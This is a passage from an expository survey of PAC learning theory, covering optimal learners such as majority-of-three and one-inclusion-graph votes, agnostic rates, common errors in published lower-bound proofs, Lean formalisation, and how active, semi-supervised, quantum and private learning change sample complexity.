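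The learner's prediction for a held-out point is wrong exactly when the edge points away from the true labelling, so the number of points it would get wrong is the number of edges leaving that labelling. Any subgraph has at most d times as many edges as vertices, so by Hall's theorem we can direct the edges so that at most d leave any vertex. Since each of the n + 1 points is equally likely to be held out, the expected risk is at most d/(n + 1). For example, with thresholds on three points, the labellings 000, 100, 110 and 111 form a path. If every edge points to the right, at most one leaves each labelling.

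Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that this learner is also optimal with high probability. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refuted the conjecture by showing that some choices of edge directions keep the expected risk optimal but give risk of order d/(δn) with probability δ, which is as bad as Markov's inequality allows.

*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) fixes the learner by training it on the first t examples, for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and taking a majority vote. The learner trained on t examples errs on the next one with probability about d/t. These probabilities add up to about d·log 4 when the sum starts at t = n/4, compared with d·log n when it starts at t = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote has risk at most 9.64·(d + log(2/δ))/n.

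### Voting among consistent classifiers

An optimal learner with high probability had already come from a different idea, which Hans Simon published in 2015. Suppose a consistent classifier has risk p, and train a second one on m separate examples. About pm of these fall where the first classifier is wrong, and the second labels all of them correctly. By the classical bound, applied inside that region, the second classifier errs on at most a fraction of order (d/(pm))·log(pm/d) of it. Both are therefore wrong with probability at most of order

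(d/m) · log(pm/d).

Since p is itself at most of order (d/m)·log(m/d), this replaces the logarithm with the logarithm of a logarithm.

Hanneke used recursion to remove the remaining logarithmic factor. In his proof, the first classifier is itself a majority vote, trained on a smaller sample and already known to have risk of order d/m, so pm/d and its logarithm are constants. Given 4^j examples, the learner trains on 3^j overlapping subsamples. Kasper Green Larsen then showed, in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022), that random subsamples also work. Bagging, a heuristic from the 1990s, draws each subsample from the data with replacement, and on the order of log(n/δ) subsamples are enough.

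### Why three voters are enough

The simplest learner of this kind splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains the same ERM learner on each, and takes a majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that this learner's expected risk is of order d/n, but their high-probability bound had an extra doubly logarithmic factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, removed that factor.

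Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the sets of objects that the three classifiers mislabel. The vote is wrong only where at least two of these sets overlap, so its risk is at most

P(E₁ ∩ E₂) + P(E₁ ∩ E₃) + P(E₂ ∩ E₃).

Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random block of m = n/3 examples mislabels x. The expected risk of one classifier is the average of p(x) over x. Because the blocks are independent, two classifiers both mislabel x with probability p(x)², so the expected overlap is the average of p(x)². Squaring reduces p(x) by a large factor when a classifier rarely mislabels x.

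How common are objects with p(x) > a? Let G be the set of these objects and β its probability. On average, a classifier's error set covers more than a fraction a of G. But about βm examples of its block fall in G, and the error set contains none of them. By the classical bound, applied to G alone, this is possible only if βm is at most of order (d/a)·log(e/a). So for some constant C,

β ≤ C · d · log(e/a) / (am).

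The average of p(x)² is the integral of 2a·P(p(X) > a) over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on β, which leaves

(2Cd/m) · ∫₀¹ log(e/a) da = 4Cd/m.

A single classifier has no such factor, and the integral of (1/a)·log(e/a) diverges near 0, which brings back the extra logarithm.

In the example with N equally likely points, suppose the learner always mislabels the first d points, in some fixed order, that its block misses. A block misses a fraction q ≈ e^(−m/N) of the points. The classifier trained on one block has risk d/N, but a second block misses only a fraction q of the points that this classifier mislabels. The classifiers from the two blocks therefore both mislabel a random point with probability about dq/N, which is at most d/(em) for every N.

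For the high-probability bound, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy study higher powers of the overlap. The expected r-th power is the average, over r random test objects, of the squared probability that one error set contains them all. They add the test objects one at a time and repeat the argument above at each step, given that the error set contains the earlier ones. With r close to log(1/δ), Markov's inequality shows that the vote's risk is at most

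10⁷ · (d + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. They had a longer proof first, and found the short one by giving the language model GPT-5.5 Pro hints from it and inspecting the arguments it produced.

The blocks must be disjoint. Simon's version trains one classifier on the first block, one on the first two blocks and one on all three. The classifiers see more data, but their errors are no longer independent. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2024) construct a class and an ERM learner for which this vote has risk of order (d/n)·log log(n/d) with probability at least 2/3. The doubly logarithmic factor therefore cannot be removed from the bound for overlapping blocks, although for disjoint blocks it came only from the analysis.

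*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) uses information theory to derive the optimal rate. It shows that the errors of a randomised majority vote of five classifiers reveal only order d information about which examples the learner trained on.

### ERM with noisy labels

In the agnostic setting, ERM attains the worst-case rate. Its expected excess risk is at most the expected maximum, over all hypotheses, of the risk minus the error rate on the sample. Summing over labellings would give a bound of order √(d·log(n/d)/n). Chaining removes the logarithm by using the fact that two hypotheses that rarely disagree have nearly equal error counts. With Mathiasen and colleagues' constant for this step, ERM's expected excess risk is at most 60·√(d/n). *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss,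 2026) gives the corresponding sample size for any ERM learner, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

The worst case, however, has L* close to ½. For general L*, Hanneke and colleagues give ERM's excess risk as at most of order

√( L*(d log(1/L*) + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.

Each term has an extra logarithm compared with the optimal rate. The logarithm in the first term has little effect when L* is near ½, but at L* = 1 per cent it multiplies that term by about 2.1.

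In the class that Hanneke and colleagues use to show that proper learners can't avoid the first logarithm, every hypothesis labels exactly d of about d/L* points 0, while the true label is 1 everywhere. Every hypothesis therefore makes d mistakes, and the learner can only choose where. One way to make this choice hard is to give d secret points slightly less probability than the others, so that the best hypothesis puts its mistakes there. Each point appears about nL*/d times in the sample, with fluctuations of order √(nL*/d). Among d/L* points, the d least frequent fall below the average by about √log(1/L*) times that amount. The learner can't reliably identify the secret points unless their shortfall is larger than this, and missing them adds excess risk of order √(L*·d·log(1/L*)/n). An improper learner avoids this excess risk by labeling every point 1.

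The paper's improper learner searches for two nearly optimal hypotheses that often disagree. Exactly one is wrong wherever they disagree, so a large share of their errors falls there, and the best error rate on the remaining objects is lower. Repeating this search removes the logarithm from the first term of the error bound but leaves a factor of log⁵(n/d) in the second.

### A leave-one-out rule for every L*

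Mathiasen and colleagues removed both logarithms in August 2026 by extending the one-inclusion graph. Noisy labels need not match any hypothesis, so their graph contains all 2ⁿ labellings of n points. Let ρ(v) be the number of errors that the best hypothesis makes on the labelling v. They direct the edges so that the number leaving v is at most

ρ(v) + 120·√(d·ρ(v)) + 7202·d.

Dividing by n gives the leave-one-out error rate, which exceeds the best hypothesis's error rate on the sample by an amount of the optimal order. For this to hold, the first term must be ρ(v) itself. An earlier construction by Philip Long had 15·ρ(v), which is useful only when L* is very small.

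To choose the directions, we put each point into a set T with probability ½ and pick the hypothesis with the fewest errors on T. If the held-out point lies outside T, its label doesn't affect the choice, so the chosen hypothesis is wrong at that point for exactly one of the two labellings that the edge joins. This hypothesis makes no more errors on T than the best hypothesis does, and its number of errors outside T differs from its number on T only by a fluctuation that chaining controls. Averaging over T divides each edge between its two ends, and Hall's theorem turns these fractions into fixed directions. Mathiasen and colleagues apply the chaining bound to every subset of the points, which lets them replace a fluctuation of order √(dn) with one of order √(d·ρ(v)) + d.

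To get a high-probability bound, the proof again averages over learners trained on the first t examples, for a range of t. The final learner turns this average into a score for each object and picks the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on a separate third of the sample. It uses a cut-off rather than a majority vote because a majority vote could double the risk, which is harmless when L* = 0 but ruins the bound otherwise. The final learner does not need L* or δ as input.

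Two papers from November 2026 narrow the gap between upper and lower bounds in related problems. Ben-David and colleagues study the case where labels are noise-free but no hypothesis fits them, and obtain their upper bound from a learner that combines memorisation with ERM. Earlier work used memorisation alone and needed a sample size of order K/ε, up to logarithms, where K is the diameter of the class. For classes of infinite diameter, their upper and lower bounds use two measures of the class that are defined differently, and they do not know whether the measures' values ever differ.

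In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, Zou (2026) allows hypotheses that are undefined for some objects, such as half-spaces with no prediction near the boundary. An undefined prediction counts as an error. ERM can fail for such classes, and the best earlier upper bound was too large by a factor of log²(d/ε). Zou combines a new leave-one-out rule with the averaging method of Mathiasen and colleagues and gets the usual agnostic rate, (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

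### How far apart the constants are

The table gives the number of examples in each theorem for half-spaces in 100 dimensions, in the realizable setting with ε = δ = 0.01.

| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for every learner (Devroye and Lugosi) | 834 |
| SVM, for half-spaces only (Bousquet and colleagues) | 29,100 |
| Vote of one-inclusion learners (Aden-Ali and colleagues) | 102,500 |
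| Any consistent hypothesis (Blumer and colleagues) | 282,000 |
| Vote over overlapping subsamples (Hanneke) | 19.5 million |
| Majority of three (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy) | 106 billion |

Two of the optimal learners have far worse guarantees here than ERM, even though ERM's bound contains the extra logarithm. The constant 10⁷ in the majority-of-three theorem is 120 million times the 1/12 in the lower bound. The theorem's leading term, 10⁷·d/n, drops below ERM's only when n/d has about 1.5 million digits. Most of this gap probably comes from the proof rather than the learner. In the example with N points, the majority vote's expected risk is at most about 3.3·d/n.

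The vote of one-inclusion learners has the smallest constant in the table for arbitrary classes, 9.64, which is about 116 times the constant in the lower bound. For expected risk, the upper bound d/n is only 5.4 times the lower bound d/(2en). In the agnostic setting, the constant for ERM is 60, about 350 times the 0.17 in the lower bound.

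## Errors in proofs and in statements of lower bounds

If a claimed lower bound exceeds the guarantee of a known learner, one of the two is false. This comparison reveals wrong rates, but it may not reveal a wrong constant, a missing condition or a theorem that covers fewer classes than its readers assume. The table lists what to check in a claimed bound.

| Error | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
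| Choosing the target after seeing the learner's output | The labelling depends on the sample | Draw the target at random before the sample |
| Using Markov's inequality in the wrong direction | The proof names no largest possible loss | Apply the inequality to that largest loss minus the actual loss |
| Going crudely from expectation to probability | The required sample stops growing as ε shrinks | Use the largest loss on the hard family instead of 1 |
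| Reading "some class" as "every class" | The theorem begins "there is a class" | Redo the construction on a set that the class in question shatters |
| Dropping conditions on ε, δ or d | Extreme values give absurd results | State the range in which the hard family exists |
| Arithmetic slips | A known learner beats the bound once numbers go in | Recompute the constant |
| Ignoring measurability | An upper bound covers every uncountable class | Add a regularity condition |

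### A target chosen too late

The following proof that d/2 examples are too few is invalid because it chooses the target after the sample is drawn. A learner receives at most d/2 examples from the uniform distribution on d shattered points and returns a classifier. The target is then chosen to agree with the sample and disagree with the classifier at every unseen point. The classifier is wrong on at least half of the points, so its risk is at least 1/2.

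Schapire and Qi (2018), in the lecture notes *COS 511*, present this argument as a warning. Its target depends on the sample, but in the learning model the target must be fixed before the sample is drawn. The conclusion is also false, because after d/2 examples a learner that memorises the labels it sees and guesses the rest has an expected risk of only about 0.30 for large d, whatever the target.

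Schapire and Qi repair the proof by drawing the target at random beforehand. They observe that the probabilities stay the same if we postpone the coin flip for an unseen point's label until that point comes up as the test point. The label is still unknown when the learner makes its choice, but it no longer depends on that choice. So the learner is wrong on half of the unseen points on average, rather than all of them, and the bound drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

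A subtler version of the error starts from the true statement that for every sample and every classifier, some target fits the sample and makes the classifier's risk high. The target may change from one sample to the next, so the statement does not give a single distribution on which the learner does badly. The proof still has to average over targets.

### From expectation to probability

A lower bound must guarantee that the loss is large often enough, but Markov's inequality only limits how often a non-negative loss can be large. The guarantee requires the reverse Markov inequality, which Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, derives by applying Markov's inequality to 1 minus the risk. This works only because the risk cannot exceed 1. Without an upper limit, a loss could have a large mean and still be zero with probability close to 1.

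Even in the right direction, the step can ruin the rate. In their Theorem 4, Devroye and Lugosi use only the fact that excess risk is at most 1. If it exceeds ε with probability less than δ, its expectation is below ε + δ. Combining this with their bound on the expectation gives a sample size of order

L*(d − 1) · min(1/ε², 1/δ²).

For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the minimum is 400, although the correct factor is 1/ε², or one million. Once ε is below δ, the formula requires no additional examples for greater accuracy, a sign that the proof gives a weaker bound than it could. Using the hard family's own maximum loss, 2γ, instead of 1 in the reverse Markov step fixes this. At the end of the paper, Devroye and Lugosi give the term as (d − 1)/ε², without the minimum, which Theorem 4 supports only when δ ≤ ε.

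### Every class or some class

Minimax risk varies among classes of dimension d. A lower bound that holds for every class bounds the smallest of these risks from below, while one that holds for at least one class bounds only the largest.

The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues covers every class with d ≥ 2, so we only need a class's dimension to apply it. One example is the class of conjunctions over k yes-or-no variables, such as "x₁ and not x₃". There are k inputs in which exactly one variable is false. A conjunction of some of the variables is false on the inputs where one of its variables is false, and true on the rest. We can therefore produce any labelling of these k inputs by choosing which variables to include, so the dimension is at least k. Every learner for conjunctions thus needs at least (k − 1)/(32ε) examples, for ε and δ in the theorem's range.

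The lower bound that Mathiasen and colleagues quote in their August 2026 paper asserts only that a hard class exists. For every learner and all admissible values of d, n, δ and L*, there are a class of dimension d and a distribution on which, with probability at least δ, the learner's excess risk is at least a constant times the optimal rate. This is enough for their purpose, because it shows that no guarantee that depends on the class only through d can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. But it implies nothing about particular classes such as conjunctions or half-spaces. As worded, it even allows the class to depend on the learner.

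For a particular class with d ≥ 2, one has to use Devroye and Lugosi's theorems, which cover every such class. Mathiasen and colleagues say in a footnote that their exact formula does not appear in the works they cite, but follows from combining the constructions there. Their weaker wording has the advantage that it can include d = 1, where a bound for every class would be false because of the class of two constant classifiers.

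Confusing the two kinds of theorem leads to false claims about ERM. For every d, some class has a consistent learner that needs order (d/ε) · log(1/ε) examples, like the one that overlooks rare points. It would be wrong to conclude that consistent learners for conjunctions pay this logarithm. There are only about 3^k conjunctions, since each variable appears plain, negated or not at all. Any consistent learner that outputs a conjunction therefore succeeds with

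(k ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples, or about 11,450 for k = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

### Conditions on ε, δ and d

Trying extreme values is a quick way to test a theorem's conditions. Sutherland does this with a theorem in the textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning*, by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, according to which every learner has a risk above (d − 1)/(32n) on some distribution. With d = 101 and n = 3 examples, the risk would have to exceed 1.04, which is impossible because risk is at most 1. Sutherland's version requires n > d/2, which rules out this case and keeps the probabilities in the hard family valid.

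Devroye and Lugosi state a lower bound of (d − 1)/(12ε) for ε < 1/2, but their proof covers only ε up to 1/12, and the bound is false near ε = 1/2. Let H contain all labellings of 100,000 points, and set ε = 0.49 and δ = 0.05. The bound is then 17,007 examples, but the learner that memorises the labels it sees and guesses the rest needs at most 10,000. With that many, its expected risk is at most 0.453 on every distribution, and its actual risk is rarely much different.

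Values of δ near 1 cause a similar problem. Van Erven (2021) points out in *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for "Understanding Machine Learning"* that no constant C satisfies ln(4/δ) ≤ C · ln(1/δ) for every δ < 1, because the right-hand side goes to zero as δ approaches 1. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(e/δ) solves this for upper bounds. A lower bound also needs a limit on δ. In the realizable setting, a learner that ignores the data and picks one of N hypotheses at random finds the target with probability 1/N. When δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, this learner needs no examples, so a lower bound of order d/ε cannot hold.

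The last condition excludes trivial classes. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues call a class trivial if it has only one hypothesis, or two hypotheses that disagree everywhere. Noisy labels make two opposite hypotheses hard to tell apart, so an agnostic theorem needs to exclude only classes with a single hypothesis. Such classes have d = 0, and van Erven notes that the textbook's sample-complexity theorems omit the condition d ≥ 1.

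### A textbook constant that was too good

Anthony and Bartlett's agnostic lower bound is √(d/(320n)). Section 28.2.2 of *Understanding Machine Learning* claims a stronger bound, with 1/8 in place of 320, but Kontorovich and Pinelis found a mistake in the calculation and report that the proof actually gives 512.

The required sample size is d/(Kε²), so the mistake inflates it by a factor of 8 × 512 = 4,096. For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the claimed minimum is 8.08 million examples, but the proof supports only about 1,970.

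Both versions have the rate √(d/n), so the error shows up only when their numerical values are compared. For the class of all labellings of 101 points, the learner that takes a majority vote at each point has an expected excess risk of at most about 0.06 per cent after 8.08 million examples. Under the claimed bound, no learner could reach even 1 per cent, sixteen times as much, with a smaller sample. Chance fluctuations are far too small to explain the difference. Van Erven's list of corrections covers the same chapter but does not include this error.

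### Measurability

The classical guarantee for consistent learners concerns the event that some hypothesis in H fits the sample but has high risk. If H is uncountable, this event may not be measurable and so may have no well-defined probability. Most textbook statements either rule this out with a technical condition or do not mention the problem.

Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, show that the condition is necessary. Each hypothesis in their class is a measurable subset of [0, 1], and points in the subset get label 1. The class consists of the empty set, the whole interval, and an uncountable chain of sets, each containing all the earlier ones. It has VC dimension 1 because, for any two points a and b, if one set contains a but not b, no other set contains b but not a.

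Every set in the chain has probability zero, but the chain is so long that its union Y has outer probability 1, meaning that every measurable set containing Y has probability 1. The learner outputs the first set in the chain that contains all the examples with label 1. If no example has label 1, it outputs the empty set, and if an example with label 1 lies outside Y, it outputs the whole interval. Its output always fits the sample.

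Let the target be the whole interval, so that every label is 1. Whenever all the examples lie in Y, the learner outputs a set of probability zero, and its risk is 1. Such samples have outer probability 1 for every n, so more data do not help. Under the classical bound, about 4,400 examples would be enough for a risk below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

Earlier examples of this failure relied on an additional axiom, such as the continuum hypothesis, but this one uses only the standard axioms of set theory. The failure affects upper bounds, and therefore claims that a lower bound is tight. The lower bounds themselves still hold because their hard families are supported on finitely many points, where the problem does not arise. Campos and colleagues leave open whether some other learner succeeds on their class. The classical guarantee does hold if H has a countable subset such that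 every hypothesis in H is a pointwise limit of hypotheses in that subset, as is true for half-spaces.

### What Lean has checked

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (2026) supplies tools for upper bounds, including a form of chaining, and reports that the formalization exposed implicit assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks. The Formal Learning Theory Kernel, a project that used AI to search for proofs under human guidance, contains 354 theorems whose proofs have no gaps. They include the equivalence between learnability and finite VC dimension, under a weaker measurability condition than Krapp and Wirth had used.

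The lower bound in the project's version of that equivalence is weaker than its documentation suggests. In *PAC Learning Theorems*, the formal statement is that for d ≥ 1, ε ≤ 1/4 and δ ≤ 1/7, the sample complexity is at least

(d − 1)/2.

This bound comes from equal masses rather than rare points, and it does not depend on ε. But the accompanying comment gives it as (d − 1)/(64ε). For d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the computer-checked minimum is 50 examples, while the comment's formula gives 157.

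The comment also cites another file for a "tight" bound of (d − 1)/(2ε), which it attributes to Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. Their paper gives (d − 1)/(2eε), for expected error. Without the factor of e, the bound is false for the class of all labellings when d is large, because the learner that memorises the labels it has seen and guesses the rest needs only about d/(2eε) examples.

The project's prose companion states a bound of order d/ε for every class with d ≥ 1, which overlooks the trivial classes. Its proof is not linked to a Lean theorem and also uses equal masses. The proof assumes that, on average, a quarter of the points remain unseen after d/(8ε) examples, which is true only when ε is above about 0.09. With d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the expected number of unseen points is about 0.0004, not the roughly 25 that the proof assumes. For noisy labels, the companion leaves the lower bound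 of order d/ε² as an exercise.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement has the intended meaning. The project's notes record several repairs to statements that did not. An early version of the lower bound required only that some number be at most the sample complexity, and zero always satisfies this. Another early theorem stated that the class of all labellings of a finite set is unlearnable, although a learner can memorise the whole set.

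One current theorem guarantees only that a learner's risk exceeds 1/8 on some distribution with probability greater than zero. Choosing the target too late, after seeing the learner's output, is enough to prove this. For a sample that repeats a single point n times, we can choose a target that disagrees with the learner's output at every other point. Under the uniform distribution on a finite set, that sample has positive probability, although it may be extremely small.

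## Which changes to the data or the learner escape the bound

The lower bounds so far apply to a learner that receives random labelled examples and only has to be accurate. They hold even if the learner has unlimited computing time, uses random bits and can output any hypothesis, so only a different kind of data can take it below them. An improper learner can sometimes save a logarithmic factor over a proper one. Extra requirements, such as privacy, raise the bounds.

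### Unlabelled data

Unlabelled objects are often much easier to obtain than labels. A hospital may hold a million scans, of which specialists have read only a few thousand. But even a learner with so many unlabelled objects that it knows their distribution exactly cannot improve on the worst-case rate, because the members of a hard family differ only in their labels.

Knowing the distribution can help in other cases. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, start from a 1991 result of Benedek and Itai. A learner that knows the distribution can list N classifiers such that every hypothesis in H disagrees with at least one of them on at most a fraction ε/2 of objects. It then only has to choose from the list, which takes order (log N + log(1/δ))/ε labels in the realizable setting. N is small if most hypotheses nearly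 coincide on the objects that occur.

In the main example, the objects are strings of k bits, and H contains k classifiers, where the i-th classifier outputs the i-th bit. This class has VC dimension log₂ k, rounded down. One special bit is a fair coin flip, and every other bit is 1 with a small probability a. Any two ordinary bits disagree with probability below 2a, so a learner that knows which bit is special only has to compare it with one ordinary bit, and the number of labels it needs does not depend on k. The learner can find the special bit from unlabelled strings, because it is the only bit that is often 1.

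Now suppose the special bit is the target and the learner has only n labelled strings. An ordinary bit matches all n labels by chance with probability at least aⁿ, so on average at least (k − 1)·aⁿ false candidates match them all. The learner can't pick out the true one until n is of order log k, which is of order d. Darnstädt and co-authors had shown that knowing the distribution never reduces the number of labels needed by more than a factor of order d, so no example can show a saving of higher order. For the class of all labellings, Golovnev and colleagues prove that knowing the distribution saves nothing, whatever the distribution is, because the label of one object gives no information about the label of another.

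Unlabelled data can save more labels when the task is harder. In *adversarially robust* learning, a classifier must stay correct when an opponent slightly alters the object. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022) describes a case where a learner needs order m labels if it has no unlabelled data, but a constant number is enough if it also has order m unlabelled objects.

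### Choosing which labels to request

In active learning, the learner sees a pool of unlabelled objects and chooses which labels to request, one at a time. For thresholds on the real line, this changes the rate completely.

Suppose the learner draws N objects and sorts them. Their labels are 1 up to some position and 0 from there on, so there are N + 1 possible labelings. The learner requests the label of the middle object. If it is 1, every object to its left also has label 1, and if it is 0, every object to its right also has label 0. Each request roughly halves the number of possible labelings, so after about log₂(N + 1) requests the learner knows all N labels. It then places its cut-off at the smallest object with label 0. Its risk exceeds ε only if none of the N objects fell in a stretch of probability at least ε that starts at the true cut-off, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^N.

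For ε = δ = 0.01, a pool of 459 objects is enough, and binary search needs 9 labels. A passive learner, which receives its labelled examples at random, needs about 389 by the two-hypothesis argument. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the passive requirement by about ten but adds only three or four labels to the binary search. Binary search therefore needs order log(1/ε) labels instead of 1/ε, although the learner still has to collect order 1/ε objects.

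The rare-points family is also easy for an active learner. It contains only d different points, so one label for each determines the whole labeling, and the learner need not request labels for thousands of copies of the heavy point. A lower bound for active learning therefore needs another construction.

Binary search can fail when the target is an interval. Take N equally likely points on a line, with N slightly below 1/ε, and let the target interval contain just one of them. A label of 0 then rules out only one position, and the learner sees only 0s until it requests the label of that point. After requesting half of the labels, it has still missed the point with probability ½, and missing it gives a risk above ε.

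Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure how far this construction goes in a given class. The star number s is the largest number of points for which some hypothesis h₀ has, for each point, a companion in H that differs from h₀ at that point and at none of the others. Without noise, and for a constant failure probability, an active learner needs at least order

max( min(s, 1/ε), d )

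labels, and order min(s, d/ε) · log(1/ε) are enough. The star number is never below d, but it can be infinite when d is small. Half-planes have d = 3 and s = ∞, because a line can cut any single point off from the rest of a circle.

The table also includes learners that can make membership queries, which are requests for the label of an object the learner has made up. The table's entries show only the dependence on ε.

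| Class | Star number | Labels, choosing from a pool | Labels, with made-up objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Intervals in [0, 1] of length at least w | about 2/w | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| All intervals | infinite | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Half-planes | infinite | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) discusses the contrast in the last two rows. Suppose a half-plane cuts one unknown point off a circle. A learner that requests labels only on the circle must search point by point. But a half-plane extends without limit, so it contains almost every distant object that lies within 90 degrees of the point it cuts off. The label of one distant object therefore tells the learner which half of the circle to search, and binary search works again. A short interval does not extend this way, so the same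 method fails. Even with made-up objects, the learner needs some sample from the distribution, because otherwise all the probability could lie in the region it has not yet resolved.

When does a pool do as well as made-up objects? Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, answers this for half-spaces in k dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin. It is enough that no hyperplane through the origin has positive probability, and that every open set of directions, taken together with the opposite directions, does. The learner then needs order

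k · log³k · log(k/(εδ))

labels. If either condition fails, some distributions force order 1/ε labels even with an unlimited pool. The pool may also have to be enormous. For k ≥ 3 and any limit on its size set in advance, some distribution meets both conditions and still forces order 1/ε labels.

These are worst cases over targets as well as distributions. If the target is an interval with probability 10 per cent, about ten random labels are usually enough to find a point inside it, and two binary searches then locate its ends. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves more generally that, with noise-free labels and finite d, any passive learner can be converted into an active one that needs asymptotically fewer labels for every non-trivial target and distribution.

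Noisy labels remove most of the advantage of active learning. In the earlier family with a heavy noise-free point and d − 1 noisy points of total probability q and bias γ, an excess risk of ε corresponds to a γ of order ε/q, and any learner needs order 1/γ² labels on most of the noisy points. An active learner can request labels only on those points, so it needs order dq²/ε² labels. Only a fraction q of a passive learner's examples are useful, so it needs order dq/ε². The active learner therefore needs about q times as many labels as the passive one, where q is about 2L*. This is about a fifth as many at L* = 10 per cent, but when L* is near ½ the active learner saves almost nothing, and the agnostic rate d/ε² stands. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every class, active learning can reduce the leading term of the label count to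 a fraction of the passive one proportional to L*.

Under Tsybakov's noise condition, active learning lowers the exponent of 1/ε. For α < 1, Hanneke and Yang show that active learners need d/ε^(2/(1 + α)) labels, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the star number. The exponent for passive learners is (2 + α)/(1 + α), so at α = ½ the label count grows as 1/ε^(4/3) for active learners, compared with 1/ε^(5/3) for passive learners.

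### Quantum examples

A quantum example is a quantum state that contains all pairs (x, y) at once, each with an amplitude equal to the square root of its probability. Measuring the state gives one ordinary example, so a quantum learner never needs more examples than a classical one. It could need fewer, because it can process many copies jointly before measuring them.

Quantum examples help greatly for some distributions. Suppose the objects are strings of k bits, all equally likely, and the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. A classical learner needs about k examples, while a constant number of quantum examples is enough. But in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf prove that a learner which must succeed on every distribution gains at most a constant factor, in both the realizable and the agnostic setting.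 They use only labellings of the shattered set that form an error-correcting code, so that an approximately correct classifier identifies the target exactly, and then calculate how often the best measurement can identify it. Counting bits would not quite prove the result, because one quantum example can carry more information than a classical one, by a factor of order log d in some cases.

Their proof assumes that the learner receives copies of the state and nothing else. Salmon, Strelchuk and Gur (2023), in *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning*, give the learner the circuit that prepares the state, which it can run forwards and backwards. In the rare-points family, Grover's quantum search algorithm then finds an object other than the heavy one in order 1/√ε runs of the circuit, where random sampling takes 1/ε. For general classes the learner searches for objects that its current hypothesis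 mislabels. It needs at most order

(d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/ε) / √ε

runs, and no learner can manage with fewer than order d/√ε. The gain is purely asymptotic. With natural logarithms and equal constants, the upper bound drops below the classical rate only when ε is less than about 10⁻³⁴.

Isogai, Yoshida and Murao (2026), in *Advantage of Sample Complexity in Quantum PAC Learning Requires Inverse Access*, prove that a learner which can run the circuit only forwards needs order (d + log(1/δ))/ε runs, as in the classical case. The quantum example determines what the circuit does to one starting state. They let the circuit act on a space of N dimensions and choose the rest of its behaviour at random. A learner with q copies of the example can then imitate q forward runs with an error of at most q(2d − 1)/(N − 1), which vanishes as N grows, so the lower bound for copies also applies to forward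 runs. The argument assumes that the learner must succeed for every N and every circuit that prepares the example.

### Learners that must also be fast

A learner that must finish in a reasonable time may need more examples than the lower bound indicates. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the example of k-term DNF formulas. Such a formula over v yes-or-no variables is true if at least one of its k conjunctions is true. For fixed k, the class has VC dimension of order v, so the lower bound is of order v/ε.

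Finding a k-term DNF formula that fits the data is NP-hard in general. The best fast learner known in 1989 avoids this by searching a larger class. Multiplying out the formula turns it into a conjunction of clauses, each of which takes one literal (a variable or its negation) from every term. For example,

(a and b) or (c and d) = (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d).

The learner treats every possible clause of at most k literals as a new variable and learns a conjunction of these variables, which is easy. But there are order v^k clauses, so the number of examples grows to order v^k/ε.

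With v = 100, k = 3 and ε = δ = 0.01, there are at most 3³⁰⁰ formulas, so a learner that can search all of them needs at most about 33,400 examples. The fast learner chooses among the subsets of about 1.3 million clauses, so the same calculation for finite classes guarantees its success only after about 91 million examples.

For some classes, more data would not be enough for a classical computer to learn quickly. Arunachalam and de Wolf cite a class, due to Servedio and Gortler, that a quantum computer can learn in polynomial time from ordinary examples. A classical computer could do so only if it could also factor Blum integers, a type of product of two primes, in polynomial time, and most experts doubt that this is possible.

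### Privacy

A learner is differentially private if replacing one example in the sample barely changes the probability of any output. Pure privacy allows that probability to change only by a factor close to 1, and approximate privacy also allows a tiny additive change.

In *Private Learning and Sanitization*, Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014) compare how many examples are needed to learn thresholds on a domain of 2^b numbers to a fixed accuracy. Without privacy, a constant number is enough for every b. With pure privacy, every learner needs order b examples. For approximate privacy, they construct a learner that needs roughly 2^(O(log* b)). Here log* b is the number of times one must take the logarithm of b to reach 1 or less, which is at most 5 for any b that could occur in practice.

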